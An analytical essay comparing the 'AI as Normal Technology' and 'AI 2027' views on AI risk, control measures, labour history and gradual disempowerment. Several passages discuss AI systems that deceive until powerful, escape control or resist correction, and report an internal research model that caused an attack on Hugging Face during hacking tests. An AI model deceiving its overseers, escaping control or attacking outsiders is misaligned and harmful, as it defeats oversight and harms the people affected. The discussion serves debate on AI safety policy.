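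Scott Alexander and colleagues disagree in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They see no reason why the limit should lie at the level of today's best humans, just as the fastest human's running speed of 25 miles per hour is no reason to think that nothing can go faster. Someone in 1980 might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters, but researchers have since found ordinary people who forecast better, and better ways of combining their forecasts.

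Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they never treated human ability as fixed. Better polling and tools would improve both people and the AI systems they compete with, so they expect the gap between the two to stay small. This correction is fair, and it makes their claim harder to refute by pointing to past improvements.

But the comparison between AI and people using AI assumes that people can trust the AI they use. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's researchers get the best AI help in the world from Agent-4, the system they need protection from. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much stronger when people can check a system with one from a different developer, or with a simpler one they understand.

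### Work as the oversight of AI

Before the Industrial Revolution, most jobs involved manual labour. Many factory workers now program machines, monitor them and deal with breakdowns. Narayanan and Kapoor predict a similar change in mental work, with more and more people employed to tell AI systems exactly what to do and check their work.

"AI as Normal Technology" uses truck drivers as an example, borrowing from the sociologist Karen Levy. Besides driving, truckers keep food at the right temperature, secure loads, inspect and repair the truck, deal with customers and paperwork, and wait for a loading bay. Levy thinks machines will take over motorway driving well before most of these tasks. A driver who fears for his job might still reasonably ask how many people employers will need for the remaining tasks and what they will pay.

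Oversight in this sense doesn't require a person to approve every decision. Narayanan and Kapoor think that such a rule would either lead people to approve decisions without checking them or lose out to cheaper and less safe methods. They prefer techniques from older kinds of engineering. An organisation can give a system access only to what its task requires, install a circuit breaker that stops it when something unusual happens, make its actions reversible and audit it regularly. A hospital could let an AI system propose changes to patient records, but keep the old version of every record and stop the system automatically if it altered a hundred in a minute.

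"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that companies will do most of the work of controlling AI systems for commercial reasons, because a badly controlled system makes too many expensive mistakes. Its best evidence is self-driving cars. Uber's self-driving unit had a lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it. Cruise was more aggressive than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and then fell behind.

"AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that social media went differently. When a car hits someone, everyone can see who is responsible, and the company's reputation suffers at once. If a recommendation algorithm makes people miserable, researchers may still be arguing about the cause years later. Market pressure should therefore work well against sudden, visible failures and badly against slow or hidden ones. It may be least effective against passive loss of control, such as the slow decline of doctors'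 skills.

### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, governments should focus on resilience and mostly avoid what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can have powerful AI. Such policies include licensing AI developers and banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

They doubt that such limits can be enforced for long. The main techniques are widely known, and the cost of training a model of any given capability keeps falling. They also think limits would create new dangers. If thousands of services depended on two or three approved models, a flaw in one model would affect every service that used it, as computer worms spread easily in the 2000s because so many people used Microsoft Windows.

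"AI as Normal Technology" uses the example of phishing, in which criminals send emails to trick people into giving up passwords. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the email is an advertisement or a fraud. The paper argues that improving spam filters and web browsers and training staff to recognise suspicious messages would be better than relying on the model's alignment. These defences work against emails written by people or by machines, whether or not the model is aligned.

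This is also a better version of the complaint that AI warnings give power to a few, because it doesn't require showing that anyone who favours restrictions is insincere. Narayanan and Kapoor list five groups that could control AI, with governments and model developers at the top, then application developers and the organisations that deploy AI, and individual users at the bottom. Restriction moves control towards the top, while resilience usually leaves it as far down as possible.

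"AI as Normal Technology" concedes that preparing for normal AI can conflict with preparing for superintelligence. Measures such as a free press, more technical expertise in government, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers would help in either case. Encouraging open-weight models would spread power if AI is normal, but would make a superintelligence harder to contain. The paper recommends encouraging them cautiously and being ready to change course. It is hard to see how governments could change course, however, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

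In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan used their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, to respond to the journalist Derek Thompson. He had accepted their view of the economy but argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justified extraordinary government action. They replied that such action tends to restrict people before any harm has occurred, burden companies that have done nothing wrong and bypass normal democratic procedures. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which inspectors can look for, but AI has no comparable bottleneck. They did not object to all restrictions, calling US export controls on computer chips a modest measure and saying that testing models before release could give defenders more time.

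*AI as Normal Technology* also warned that governments had been reluctant to pay for resilience, and that if this continued they might be forced into the restrictions the paper opposes. On this account, ordinary people's good sense is not enough, and someone also has to pay for spam filters, hospital audits and inspectors, ideally in advance.

### What if the danger comes before diffusion?

Alexander and colleagues think that Narayanan and Kapoor focus too much on cautious users, such as hospitals buying software, when the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions, often without involving their hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such surveys mix very different uses. In one by the American Medical Association, a majority of doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about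 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

A much stronger objection, from Alexander and colleagues, is that AI companies get each new model first, know how to use it and face little regulation. A system could therefore speed up AI research, gain abilities that nobody outside the company knew about and act on them before any customer had used it. Hospitals' caution would not help, because the danger would arise before any hospital had to decide whether to use the system.

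This objection defeats the argument that slow diffusion will keep people safe. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge part of it in their May 2026 essay, writing that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They were discussing people who misuse AI, but the same is true of a misaligned system that acts on its own, so their case for safety has to rest on control and resilience.

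The guide answers in part that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so the system could not remove them by improving its own design. A system that had made itself a brilliant chemist would still need materials, equipment and time for experiments to finish. Alexander and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could influence the officials and companies that control such things. They compare ordinary security measures to a good password, which protects people from common criminals but not from Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. They also say that AI companies need alignment for the same reason that intelligence agencies try to make sure their own staff are loyal.

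Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that organisations extend trust gradually. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone gave it an important job. A deceptive system might behave well until it had more power, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internal workings, which an employer cannot do with a dishonest employee, and they can use other AI systems to help.

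The argument about gradual trust is convincing for hospitals and banks but weaker for AI companies, which have strong reasons to give their newest and least familiar system difficult research work straight away. Testing can also be dangerous. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that a research model used only inside the company was mainly responsible for the July attack, which began during safety-related tests of the model's hacking abilities. The attack was far from a catastrophe, but it shows that a system can harm outsiders before its release.

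Narayanan and Kapoor's final defence is to protect the computers, laboratories and institutions that an escaped system would have to attack. Better cybersecurity would help against a rogue AI system as well as against criminals. But slow diffusion could weaken this defence if defenders were still learning to use tools that the attacking system could already use well. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend encouraging defenders to adopt AI, which means their safety plan requires some kinds of diffusion to be fast.

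The two sides also disagree about what to do while the danger remains uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and research might reveal whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers once gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements settled the question. Alexander and colleagues reply that people made the same kind of argument about Covid-19 in early 2020, when the evidence that it would become a pandemic was still incomplete. They accuse Narayanan and Kapoor of treating uncertainty as safety, which is only partly fair, since the two want more research and many precautions. But AI differs from the asteroid because companies are building more capable systems while the research continues.

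### What the two camps agree on

In July 2025, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. The workshop led to *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, wrote the first draft, and Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen revised it with him.

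The statement depends on the term "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence), by which its authors mean AI systems that can do virtually everything people can, as well as the best humans but faster and more cheaply. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI is close. Until then, they expect people to move to another part of their job when AI automates one part, and industries to hand over tasks slowly. They also agree that if anyone builds and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, the result will not be normal at all.

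This is probably the most important sentence in the exchange for the elite objection, because it shows that the most careful defenders of adaptation claim only that the kind of AI people could not adapt to in time is unlikely to arrive soon. They do not claim that people could adapt to anything.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody can create strong AGI in a laboratory, because a system would have to learn from long experience in the real world, which limits the pace of progress. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expect strong AGI much sooner, once AI has automated AI research. When they signed the joint statement, their median dates were 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively. All five thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that even then AI might not be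 able to book a flight to Paris reliably.

Test results will not easily settle the dispute, because both camps expected AI to do extremely well on tests. They thought it could match expert humans on most existing benchmarks, including a set of unfamiliar puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3, by 2027 or 2028. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 with the foundation's standard set-up, and 99.9% with another that used features designed by OpenAI. Kokotajlo and colleagues can take this as a sign of what is coming, while Narayanan and Kapoor can say that they predicted high scores and never thought such scores would show how useful a system is at work.

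Despite their rivalry, the two camps agree on several policies. Both consider alignment unsolved and say that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They oppose letting today's systems run data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions on their own. They also want independent auditors to examine the most advanced systems during and after training, and companies to be required to disclose their safety measures.

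Both also say that rapid improvement in AI abilities would be dangerous, and possibly catastrophic, if it happened in secret. Narayanan and Kapoor come closest here to accepting the objection about AI companies. They still doubt that AI research could run away as it does in *AI 2027*, but they want the public to learn quickly about new abilities, safety failures and control methods. Slow diffusion cannot guarantee that people will have enough time to adapt, but the kind of disclosure that OpenBrain avoids would give them more.

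### What Narayanan and Kapoor have written since

Narayanan gave a lecture at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in early July 2026 and published it as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. He defended the framework "unless and until" there was a sudden break with the past, caused for instance by AI systems improving themselves. He said that researchers should take self-improvement seriously, but that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. Around then he told Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that the great changes would still take "decades, not months or years".

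The two keep an *at a glance* list of their most important essays. In early September 2026, no title on it referred to the Hugging Face attack, although they may have discussed the attack elsewhere. This is a pity, because the attack is a much more direct test of their views on control and resilience than the employment figures are.

The list does include an August essay on self-improvement, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. A July paper with the same subtitle, by Kirgis and colleagues, describes two case studies in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that performing well on well-defined tasks is not enough to produce good research. But two cases are very few, and AI companies have released stronger models since.

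The guide says in a footnote that the whole normal-technology thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement. Whether AI can do AI research is therefore a better test of the thesis than how many firms use AI, but AI companies can see the answer long before anyone else.

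## How people adapted to earlier technological change

If AI spreads slowly, people will have time to adapt, and history is the main evidence for how they would use that time. Economists have measured three episodes especially well: English handloom weavers after the power loom, American telephone operators after the dial telephone, and American factory towns after a surge in Chinese imports. Chinese competition isn't a technology, but it also eliminated particular kinds of work, and economists can use official records to follow the same workers for almost twenty years.

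In all three episodes the economy eventually recovered. The recovery mostly benefited people who had never held the lost jobs.

### The handloom weavers

Handloom weavers at first gained from mechanisation. In the late eighteenth century, spinning machines put women who spun at home out of work, but they also made yarn cheap and plentiful in Britain, and weavers still had to turn it into cloth by hand. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2017) that the number of handloom weavers in the cotton industry rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. In the best years they earned two or three times as much as a labourer.

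Handloom weavers' high pay made it worth replacing them. Edmund Cartwright began work on a power loom in 1784 and spent about £30,000 without producing one that made money. William Horrocks built a profitable one in the early 1800s, though it was only about half as fast as a good hand weaver. It could compete because factories ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day and hired women to operate it for less than a handloom weaver earned. Another new machine, which prepared the yarn, allowed each woman to run two looms. Allen calculates that if weavers' pay had stayed at its lower 1770 level, a power loom would have had to run twice as fast to be profitable, a speed inventors reached only around 1820.

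| Year | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Cloth woven by power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | Hundreds | 0% |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 100,000 | 55% |
| 1845 | 60,000 | 225,000 | 95% |
| 1860 | 10,000 | 400,000 | 100% |

Handloom weavers' pay collapsed in the 1820s, well before most of their jobs disappeared. Their number fell by 5% between 1820 and 1832, so someone who counted only jobs might have concluded that they were coping. By the middle of the century, building labourers earned three to four times as much as the remaining weavers, who lived at bare subsistence.

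Allen's figures are totals of weavers and don't track individuals, so they don't show how many found better work and how many kept weaving into old age. It is clearer who gained. Buyers got cheaper cloth, mill owners made profits, and women found jobs in the new factories, though at low pay.

Later generations of weavers also learned to use the machines well. Bessen found that an American weaver in 1902 produced over 25 times as much cloth per hour as one in 1802, by running seven or eight power looms at once. Much of the labour saving came from what weavers had learned rather than from new inventions. Critics of AI warnings have this kind of adaptation in mind, but it took a century, by which time the people who had mastered the handloom had died.

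Low wages also helped some weavers keep their jobs. In Ulster, linen weavers still worked by hand in the 1840s because their wages were too low for power looms to be worth buying. Mill owners began to install power looms in the 1850s, after famine and emigration had reduced the number of workers and pushed up wages.

### Sixty years of slow wages

Figures in *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) suggest that pay in Britain as a whole rose very little while weaving declined. Output per worker grew by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but real wages, meaning wages adjusted for the cost of living, grew by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker grew by 90% and real wages by 123%.

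If wages had grown steadily within each period, they would have risen over a 40-year working life by about 8% in the first period and about 70% in the second. A person born in 1780 could reasonably have said that industrialisation had done very little for workers, and their great-grandchild that it had done a lot.

Allen thinks the later prosperity depended partly on profits made while workers' pay was barely rising. In his account, new technology increased the demand for machines and buildings, so profits rose from about 20% of national income in the late eighteenth century to over 40% in the mid-nineteenth. Owners invested much of this money, and once they had built most of what the new technology required, wages began to rise along with output.

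Other economic historians disagree. Gregory Clark believes that wages grew faster and output more slowly than Allen's sources suggest, though Allen finds Clark's figures unconvincing. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, accepts that workers' purchasing power lagged behind output per worker. But he finds that labour's share of national income hardly changed, and that wages roughly kept pace with productivity when measured against the prices of what workers produced rather than what they bought. He also finds that productivity grew only modestly, which limited how much wages could rise.

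If Crafts is right, the machines did not cause the shift in income from workers to owners, which supports the optimists' view. But it would also mean that early industrial Britain never experienced rapid labour-saving progress on the scale people now expect from AI, so its recovery is weaker evidence that a society can cope with such progress.

### Telephone operators

In 1920, more white, American-born women under 20 worked as telephone operators than in any other job. They connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. AT&T, their main employer and the country's largest, then began introducing dial telephones, which let customers place calls themselves. By 1940, machines had replaced operators in over half of the American network.

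AT&T automated its telephone exchanges one city at a time, so Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, could compare cities that had switched with similar cities that hadn't. After a city switched, the number of women aged 16 to 25 who worked as operators fell immediately and permanently by 50% to 80%. Operators made up only about 2% of employment in this age group, but most held the job only briefly, so many more young women would have passed through it. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that automation may have closed off a possible first job for 10% to 15% of young women in the most affected age groups.

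Even so, young women in those cities were as likely to have a job as before. More of them became typists, secretaries and restaurant workers, for similar or slightly lower wages. Newspapers printed more advertisements for these jobs after a switch, which suggests that employers had found work for the women who were now available. Where employers had less use for them, as in manufacturing cities or during the Great Depression, the new jobs did not fully replace the old ones.

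The existing operators were harder to trace because many changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross found them through family trees on a genealogy website and compared them with women of the same age and marital status who lived in the same type of neighbourhood. Ten years after the earlier census, operators from cities that had switched were less likely to be working, and those who did work were more likely to have moved to a lower-paid occupation. Some had found other jobs in the telephone industry. Older women were especially likely to have stopped working.

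A girl leaving school in 1930 could learn to type instead of learning to use a switchboard, but a 35-year-old operator had to give up a skill she already had and compete with that girl for a beginner's job.

The conditions for adapting were also fairly good, because AT&T automated one occupation and did it slowly. Of the 2,846 smaller cities in the main comparison, only 261 had automated by 1940. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, another paper by Feigenbaum and Gross, explains that the company took nearly a century to automate call switching because almost everything else it did depended on the operators. Typing pools and restaurants therefore never had to absorb all the country's operators at once, and nobody was automating typing at the same time.

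### Factory towns after the China shock

China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and its exports put heavy pressure on American makers of textiles, furniture and other goods. Economists had expected laid-off workers to move to other towns or industries, which would spread the damage thinly across the country. In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) tested this with Census Bureau records from 2000 to 2019.

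The unit of analysis is the commuting zone, a group of counties that share a labour market. The table shows how a zone with one standard deviation more exposure to Chinese imports differed from a less exposed one. The first three rows give changes since 2000 in percentage points of the zone's working-age population in 2000.

| Effect of greater exposure | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.84 | −1.38 |
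| Other jobs | +0.52 | +3.49 |
| All jobs | −0.32 | +2.11 |
| Share of current working-age residents with a job | −1.36 | −0.98 |

The 2010 figures for other jobs and all jobs are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The 2019 figure in the last row is too, but only narrowly. By 2019, though, the exposed places had clearly gained more jobs than they had lost. Most of the rapid growth came after 2014, more than a decade after the shock began. The share of residents with a job still seems to have fallen, because the population also grew.

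Former factory workers got few of the new jobs. Most went to young people who had been children in 2001 and to immigrants taking their first job in the United States. Both groups worked in health care, schools, shops, hotels and restaurants, mainly in industries that pay less than manufacturing.

The factory workers did not move away, either. They became less likely to work in another part of the country than similar workers from less exposed places, and more of them took local jobs outside manufacturing. Their employment rate fell by almost one percentage point by 2010 and had mostly recovered by 2019, but their earnings had not fully recovered. The workers who had earned the most in 2000 had nearly caught up with their counterparts elsewhere by 2019, while those who had earned the least lost more jobs and were less likely to move up to a well-paid one.

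Americans everywhere could buy cheaper goods, which made up for some of the damage. But Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) conclude in *On the Persistence of the China Shock* that average real incomes probably fell in a substantial share of commuting zones, even on generous estimates of what consumers saved.

The China shock counts against the elite objection, because in this case experts overestimated how well ordinary people would adapt. For nearly two decades after China's export boom began, many economists and policymakers remained confident that American workers were adjusting well, though laid-off furniture workers in North Carolina had good reason to doubt this.

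### Young workers in 2026

The best current evidence on AI and jobs comes from the payroll company ADP, which handles pay for about one in six American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used ADP's records up to June 2026 and found no sign that AI had displaced workers across the economy. But in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

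The 19% is how far young workers' employment in exposed occupations fell short of keeping pace with less exposed jobs, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Suppose an exposed occupation employed 1,000 young people when ChatGPT was released, and employment in less exposed jobs then grew by 10%. Keeping pace would have meant 1,100 young workers, and a 19% gap would leave 891. Of the 209 missing jobs, 109 would have existed at the start, and the other 100 would be jobs that were never added.

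The gap has grown steadily since Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported it in August 2025. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), where the research was done, reports that the pattern remains after accounting for interest rates and remote work, and after excluding the technology industry. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

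A June research note from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes a study by Johnston and Makridis, who found that employment up to 2024 had risen in sectors more exposed to AI, and work by Tucker, who found that early-career hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT appeared. Some of that decline may have started before people were using AI, so AI may not have caused all of it. These findings could all be correct, since an industry can grow while it hires fewer beginners, but the size of AI's effect is still uncertain.

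Experienced telephone operators lost out while young women as a group kept working, whereas in 2026 the experienced workers are doing fine and the young ones are not. The two cases may differ less than this suggests, because an occupation can shrink without layoffs if employers stop hiring beginners. Much of the decline in factory jobs after the China shock happened this way, as fewer young men went into manufacturing.

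The most important question is where the missing young workers have gone. If people who would have become programmers are finding decent work elsewhere, they are adapting much as the future typists did. If they aren't, the age group that did most of the adapting in the past is having trouble this time. A gap measured within exposed occupations can't show which is happening. The finding that experienced workers still have their jobs shouldn't be relied on too much either, because a steady number of jobs can hide falling pay, as the weavers' case shows.

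### Lawyers, status and unrest

The economist Tyler Cowen expects AI to hurt different people from those who suffered in the past. In a speech reported in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he said that AI would change most jobs without causing mass unemployment. He said the likely losers are lawyers, consultants and finance partners who spent decades collecting elite credentials. The winners will be people who take the initiative to work out how to use AI, including immigrants and workers in poorer countries who never had those credentials.

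Cowen thinks losing status hurts people more than gaining it pleases them, so the adjustment will be painful even if nearly everyone has a job. But he expects life to feel "more normal, maybe happier" for most Americans. He also estimates that 40% to 50% of the economy, including government, universities and health care, will be very slow to adjust, so he expects AI to raise annual growth only from 2% to 2.5%.

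If Cowen is right, some of the alarm about AI among educated people may be anxiety about their own position. That would support the elite objection's account of who is worried, but so far the ADP data don't support his prediction. A 50-year-old partner in a law firm belongs to the group with no gap, and the exposed occupations include customer service, which is not an elite profession. However, Cowen is mainly talking about status, which payroll records don't measure.

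Peter Turchin, who studies why societies break down, agrees that AI threatens highly educated workers but thinks the consequences could be far worse. He contrasts these workers with horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from 21 million to 3 million between 1900 and 1960, partly because of cars and tractors. Horses had no social power, so their decline caused no political trouble. But educated people have skills and connections, and when they can't get the positions they expected, some of them, whom Turchin calls counter-elites, organise against the government.

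Turchin worries most about lawyers. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 by 2010. He cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal work. Robespierre, Lenin and Castro all trained as lawyers. Turchin expects people to learn to work with AI in the long run, but only after about a decade of severe instability.

The list of revolutionaries is weak evidence because it leaves out the countries where disappointed lawyers found something else to do. Turchin has also conceded to a reader that the number of Americans at the age most prone to revolt is now falling, although he thinks other causes of unrest matter more.

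Still, Turchin identifies a problem that Cowen passes over. Cowen treats the professionals' loss of status as mostly their own misfortune. But if Turchin is even partly right, the political conflict that follows when lawyers fail to adapt to AI could also hurt a nurse or a bus driver who has adapted well.

### The optimists' argument

In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, an essay published by the libertarian Cato Institute in November, Rikki Schlott (2026) says history is a helpful guide to AI and that technology makes lives better. The evidence supports her over long periods. British real wages more than doubled in the second half of the episode Allen describes. Many Americans in the 1920s and 1930s wrongly feared that lost jobs would never be replaced. Even the towns hit hardest by Chinese imports eventually gained jobs.

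To explain why new work kept appearing, Allen draws on a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. In this model, when machines take over a task, the people who used to do it become cheaper to hire. That gives companies a reason to invent new tasks for people, and these can bring employment and wages back up. The women who became typists instead of operators fit this pattern well.

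But the explanation only works as long as people can do some of the new tasks better or more cheaply than machines can. Hand weavers eventually lost that advantage. Their work became well paid when machines took over spinning, and the high wages then encouraged inventors to mechanise weaving too. This took decades because it required a different machine, so many weavers had years of good pay first. If a general-purpose AI system could learn a new task within months of people moving into it, those people might have to move again before they had finished retraining. Today's AI is far from doing that for every job, but even Narayanan and Kapoor accept that sufficiently general AI would break the historical pattern.

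### Russell's chicken

The economist Kaushik Basu, writing in Mint, uses an example from the philosopher Bertrand Russell to illustrate the problem of induction, which is that a pattern found in all past experience may still break. A chicken gets used to the farmer's friendly visits every morning. Each visit gives it more reason to expect another, until one morning the farmer wrings its neck.

Taken alone, the example would be an equally good reason to doubt that the sun will rise, and nobody can live without relying on experience. We need to ask how much we can infer from a particular record.

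A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough estimate of the risk that remains after a clean record. If something has never happened in *n* similar cases, and we started with no idea how likely it was, the chance that it happens in the next case is 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). If there had been 20 great technological changes and none had ended in a permanent loss of control, the chance that the next one does would be 1 in 22, or about 4.5%. With 100 changes, it would be about 1%. These figures aren't a forecast, because we also know something about how past machines worked. People could tell that a telephone exchange wouldn't take control of the world without consulting a long record of earlier technologies. But the figures do show that a clean record of this length couldn't by itself make the danger negligible.

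The rule also assumes that AI resembles earlier technologies in the way that matters, and the historical record is of very little use in testing that assumption. A power loom could ruin a weaver, but it could not hide a fault from its owner, copy itself to another mill or resist being switched off. Cartwright gave up his experiments after a 400-loom mill using his invention burned down in the 1790s. Power weaving came back because other inventors kept working and mill owners could make money from it. The record is therefore informative about technologies that people couldn't stop because they were profitable, but it has no example of a machine that worked to prevent its own correction.

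A critic could reply that AI systems are tools too, and that assuming they will resist correction begs the question. This is a fair objection, because history doesn't show that they will, and anyone who thinks so needs evidence from AI itself. But the critic can't use the history of looms and telephones to show that people would cope if AI systems did resist.

Better comparisons might be things that do respond to our attempts to control them, such as bacteria that evolve resistance to antibiotics or burglars who learn to open new locks. People have lived with both for a long time without defeating either. That is mildly encouraging about AI systems that resist control in limited ways, but less so about superintelligence, because bacteria don't plan and burglars are no smarter than the police.

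Basu thinks that people, unlike the chicken, which could only have spent its last days in panic, can change what they do before the danger arrives, for example by pausing the development of the most advanced AI. He doubts that companies will do this on their own because they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by pressing ahead whatever its rivals do, even though all of them might be better off if everyone slowed down. He therefore wants companies and governments to agree on limits. He also thinks that a few very rich people using AI to end democracy is a more realistic danger than AI agents getting out of control, and he proposes a special tax on extreme wealth.

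Acting early is essential if the loss of control could be permanent, but in all three episodes people did most of their adapting after the change. Horrocks had about 50 power looms running in 1800 and patented his improved design in 1802. Even so, the number of handloom weavers grew by 56,000 between 1806 and 1820. Joining the trade was reasonable, because weaving paid well for most of that time and the early power looms were slow. The newcomers judged the trade by what it had paid so far, and most of them would have been in the middle of their working lives when wages collapsed.

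## Gradual Disempowerment, or how adaptation could lead to loss of control

For the new handloom weavers, a sensible choice turned out badly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a similar argument about everybody. Kulveit and colleagues expect people, firms and governments to adopt AI one decision at a time, because it does something better or more cheaply. Together these decisions could remove people's influence over the economy, the state and culture, without any AI system plotting against anyone. Kulveit and colleagues agree with the critics that people will adapt, but think this adaptation could cause the loss of control.

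### Why institutions serve people

Institutions serve people partly because people vote, complain and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need them. A firm without workers makes nothing, and a government without taxpayers cannot pay its police. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has held throughout history.

If AI does the work people do now, firms can still make a profit and governments can still achieve growth and security without looking after people. Where institutions already reward things that harm people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively. Kulveit and colleagues argue that problems in the economy, the state and culture would also make one another worse. People might eventually be unable to influence anything important, or even to feed themselves.

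| Area | Why it serves people now | What AI could replace | How the loss spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Firms need workers, and workers spend their wages | Labour, then decisions about buying and investing | People have less money for unions, lawsuits and campaigns |
| State | Governments need taxpayers, soldiers, officials and consent | Wage taxes, policing, administration and legal work | Laws protect jobs and property less well |
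| Culture | People create ideas and pass them on, and ideas compete for their attention | Writers, musicians, advisers and friends | Giving AI more power starts to seem normal |

CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* illustrates the economic part of gradual disempowerment with an imaginary manufacturer, Hammer Co. A technology company starts selling robots that make hammers much faster than people, along with AI agents that can run the office. If Hammer Co. refuses them, a rival can buy them and charge less. The owner may at first check everything the agents order, but a competitor who approves orders unread will be quicker.

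Governments depend on people for labor as well as money. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, which gives a ruler some reason not to order it. Judges and officials can refuse to apply a law where the result would be absurd. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could take over much of this work, and that politicians would still sign the laws but may ask AI systems which ones to pass, how to write them and what existing law means.

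The argument also applies to culture. In the past, culture had to keep people productive enough to survive, so movements that persuaded their followers to stop working stayed small or died out. If machines produced everything, a movement could spread even if it made its followers helpless. AI systems would also write many of the songs, news stories and messages that shape what people want.

Suppose Hammer Co. replaces its workers with robots. Their union loses their dues and can no longer afford a lobbyist, so ministers hear mostly from the company that sells the robots. The next employment law makes it easier to replace people. Meanwhile, the former workers spend their evenings talking to AI companions that never suggest they go to a meeting.

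People could try to use one area of society to repair damage in another, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that this only moves the burden. If the government taxes robots and pays everyone an income, people depend on the government to keep supporting them just when it needs them less.

### A state that lives on AI revenue

This could happen even if everyone got richer, as the revenue of an imaginary country illustrates. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

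| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages and on what workers buy | 80 | 40 |
| Taxes on AI firms | 0 | 140 |
| Taxes on other firms | 20 | 20 |
| Total revenue | 100 | 200 |
| Wage-related tax lost in a one-week general strike | 1.5 (1.5% of revenue) | 0.8 (0.4%) |
| Tax lost if one of four equal AI firms leaves | None | 35 (17.5%) |

After the change, a telephone call from one AI firm worries the finance minister far more than a general strike does.

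The government's spending changes too. Suppose that before AI, spending $2 billion on training raised people's yearly earnings by $10 billion, which brought in $3 billion a year at a tax rate of 30%. Once machines can do most of the jobs that people train for, the same courses raise earnings by only $2 billion and bring in $0.6 billion. A $2 billion power station for data centres raises AI firms' taxable profits by $12 billion, which brings in $3 billion at a rate of 25%. Even an official who wishes nobody harm would then recommend the power station, because it brings in more revenue.

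This leaves elections in place but removes a pressure that has often supported them, the government's need for its citizens' taxes. Charles I ruled England without Parliament for eleven years and recalled it in 1640 because he needed taxes to fight the Scots. A ruler in his position with enough income from AI firms might not have to call a parliament at all.

*AI and the Economy* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same growth in revenue. It argues that AI will enlarge the tax base, so governments can collect more without raising rates and spend it on schools, courts, health care and transport. The government in the example could afford all this, since its revenue doubles. But it might not need educated workers, so voters would have to insist on the schools, with little leverage if the government refused.

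### Where the comparison with oil fails

Some countries, called rentier states, already live on money that their citizens do little to earn. Kulveit and colleagues use them as evidence that governments listen less to people whose taxes they don't need. In *You Will Eat The Bugs*, Woodhouse gives the example of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, taken from the paper *The Intelligence Curse*. The country has trillions of dollars' worth of minerals, and its government earns money by leasing mines to foreign companies. Woodhouse says this gives the government no incentive to invest in education or decent housing, and most Congolese remain very poor.

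The position paper *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia, where the government has used oil money to provide subsidies and public jobs. Saudi Arabia is a better warning than the paper suggests, because its citizens are fairly well off but cannot vote their government out.

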